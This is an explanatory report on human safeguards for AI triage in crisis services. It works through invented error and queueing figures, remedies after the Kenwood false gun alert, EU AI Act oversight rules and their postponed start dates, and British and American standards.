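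Expiry dates help remove outdated warnings, but someone has to review each one. If a city had 1,000 warnings under a 365-day rule like Seattle's and each review took 10 minutes, the reviews would take about 167 hours a year. An accurate warning could disappear because nobody had time to review it. The city could instead mark an old warning "not verified since May 2024" and delete it as soon as it learned that the person had moved.

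### The 1,000 contacts with two safeguards

Return to the invented service whose staff trust the label, where 73 people get a response they don't need and nobody finds the 20 missed cases. Suppose that all 80 correctly flagged people get help, and add two safeguards with these invented effects:

- Counsellors ask every contact about suicidal thoughts, a plan, means and timing before they see the label. This reveals 15 of the 20 missed cases and cuts the escalated false alarms from 81 to 30. It also produces 8 new false alarms among the 810 people whom the model had correctly left unflagged.
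- Supervisors read the original conversation instead of a summary. They then approve 10% of the false alarms instead of 90%, but also refuse 5% of the real emergencies.

| | Urgent people who get help | Urgent people who don't | Responses nobody needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither safeguard | 80 | 20 | 73 |
| Questions first | 95 | 5 | 34 |
| Original conversation | 76 | 24 | 8 |
| Both | 90 | 10 | 4 |

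With both safeguards, the number of people in urgent need who get no help halves, and nearly all the unneeded responses disappear. But adding the second safeguard to the first prevents 30 unneeded responses while also denying help to 5 people who need it. A service that sends mental health workers might therefore leave out the second safeguard, while one that can only send armed police might include it. The 5 people would still be in contact with a counsellor, who could ask again.

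The last column may be too optimistic, because the false alarms that remain after the questions are likely to be hard for anyone to recognize. If supervisors approved half of the 38 instead of a tenth, there would be 19 unneeded responses.

Both safeguards also take time. Suppose that ten counsellors and one supervisor handle 80 contacts an hour, so 1,000 contacts take 12.5 hours. The questions lengthen the average contact from 6 minutes to 6.5, and reading a conversation takes the supervisor 5 minutes instead of one. The number of requests falls from 161 to 133, but the supervisor's work rises from 2.7 hours to 11.1. The earlier queueing formulas give these long-run averages:

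| Staff and safeguards | Unflagged wait for a counsellor | Wait for a supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 counsellors, 1 supervisor, neither safeguard | 1.4 min | 0.3 min |
| 10 counsellors, 1 supervisor, both safeguards | 3.3 min | 39 min |
| 11 counsellors, 2 supervisors, both safeguards | 1.2 min | 1.2 min |

Without more staff, a person about to attempt suicide could wait 39 minutes for approval, and the safeguard might do more harm than the errors it prevents. Adding one counsellor and one supervisor would remove nearly all the delay. The calculation leaves out the time counsellors spend with texters while they wait for a decision, so the actual workload would be somewhat higher.

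A small service has less spare capacity. With one counsellor and 8 contacts an hour, the extra 30 seconds alone would raise the wait for unflagged people from 27.8 minutes to 49.6. The questions would still reveal 15 of the missed people, but only after they had waited almost twice as long. Such a service might send the questions automatically while people are in the queue, which takes none of the counsellor's time but relies on frightened people answering a machine honestly.

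### Why system changes usually rank above training

Safety specialists generally prefer changing equipment or procedures to telling people to be more careful. *RCA²* (2015), guidance from the National Patient Safety Foundation in the United States, sorts remedies for hospital accidents into three groups by strength. The stronger remedies include simpler processes and "forcing functions", which make the wrong action impossible. Intermediate remedies include software changes and more staff. The weakest include training, new policies, warnings and double checks.

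Training has to work for every person on every shift, but people forget, leave or get tired. A form that won't open without the original evidence works the same way for everyone, including a newcomer at 3 a.m. For example, if an alert is cancelled and each of its 15 recipients has a 5% chance of missing the cancellation, the chance that at least one of them misses it is 54%. Training that halved each person's chance to 2.5% would lower that to 32%. Cutting the list to 5 people without any training would lower it to 23%, and that effect wouldn't wear off.

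The ranking is a rule of thumb based largely on experience, and system changes can fail too. The Copenhagen alert, for example, was a software change with no clear benefit. New equipment also requires some training. A service can retrain its staff within weeks while it waits for a supplier to redesign a screen.

### Testing the ranking on the Kenwood remedies

The Baltimore Banner reports the remedies that Maryland's Inspector General for Education recommended after the false gun alert at Kenwood, and Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describes those that the school system and the police planned.

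| Remedy | Source | Would it have stopped the police response? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review how many people receive alerts | Inspector general | Yes, if principals no longer received unchecked alerts |
| Use the Omnilert app instead of text messages | Inspector general | Perhaps, if the cancellation stayed visible beside an enlarged image |
| Train executive staff and police twice a year | Inspector general | Perhaps |
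| Remind staff about alerts at annual safety training, and have administrators take concerns to a named director | School system | Perhaps, if the director could be reached that evening |
| Remind school officers of after-hours procedures | Police | Only if the procedures include checking whether an alert is still active |

The ranking fits this case fairly well. The school system's own remedies mostly rely on people remembering a procedure, but the principal had already tried to contact safety staff before learning of the cancellation. A reminder to contact them adds little unless someone always answers. Naming a director is more useful because people then at least know whom to call.

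Both of the inspector general's system remedies address the point where the information was lost, but neither is certain to work. The first, a recommended review of the list, could leave the same 15 recipients in place. The second aims to give everyone the same view of an alert, but that view could still omit the cancellation. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

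None of these remedies lets the local precinct check an alert for itself. If dispatchers had been able to look up an alert's status before sending a car, the principal's mistake would probably have ended with a phone call.

The remedies also do not prevent false alerts. After the later false alert at Parkville High School, police searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Better handling of cancellations helps only when a reviewer has recognized the mistake.

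### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act classes much triage software as "high-risk", which places legal duties on the companies that supply it and the services that use it. The category includes AI meant to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", to dispatch responders or set their priority, or to triage emergency patients, according to the wording quoted in the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*.

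The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software as high-risk if it listens to live calls and alerts the call-taker to a possible emergency, or if it picks out urgent calls in a queue, even if a person makes the decision. The Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the same examples and also lists chatbots that triage people contacting mental health crisis services.

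Two of the exclusions matter for the pathways in earlier sections. The first covers software that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords, which is excluded because it doesn't classify the calls. But a transcript that omits a "not" can mislead a call-taker as badly as a wrong score.

The other concerns systems that detect a danger without an emergency call. Under the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, these count as emergency dispatch systems only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. A gun-detection system like the one at Kenwood, whose alerts go to school staff, could therefore fall outside this category. The draft also puts software that monitors school hallways for bullying outside the education category, though it could still be high-risk if it identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric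 data.

### The postponed start dates

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were behind schedule.

| Type of system | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Emergency triage and dispatch software in the Act's list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that is high-risk because it is a medical device or part of another regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
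| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The rules could therefore start eight months apart for two triage tools that do nearly the same job, if only one is a medical device. Other systems in use before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private crisis line that kept an old model without significantly changing its design might never have to comply, although drift tends to make old models less accurate.

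### Does the Act require oversight that works?

The Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so it does not require a second approval to send an ambulance or police.

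Raising awareness of automation bias is similar to training, which is one of the weaker remedies. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even a well-designed screen may not help a supervisor who has too many cases to read.

The Act leaves room for stronger safeguards. Suppliers can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the service to adopt, and the measures must match the risk. A supplier could meet this duty with software that does not score incomplete cases or that hides the label until the counsellor has made a judgement. A supplier could also try to meet it with a warning and an override button. How much the Act protects callers will depend on whether regulators accept that as "effective" oversight.

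The July 2026 regulation also softened a duty on training. Suppliers and services previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### Standards in Britain and the United States

The EU Act does not protect callers in Seattle, although a Danish company supplies the software there. British and American services follow other rules, many of which apply to health software or emergency calls in general.

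In England, two NHS standards cover the safety of health software, whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both require a log of hazards, a written case that the system is safe enough, and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. These requirements are close to the hazard analysis described earlier.

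In the United States, the FDA regulates some triage software as a medical device. Federal law exempts certain software that advises health professionals if it meets a set of conditions. One is that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to show staff the information behind a score. Software that only helps police decide where to send officers isn't a medical device, so these rules don't apply to it.

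Professional standards for American 911 centres have traditionally emphasized speed. NENA, the association for 911 professionals, published a standard in 2020 under which centres should answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. A centre could meet that standard on a day when a caller like Pamela Hogan waited ten hours, because the standard measures only how quickly someone answers the phone.
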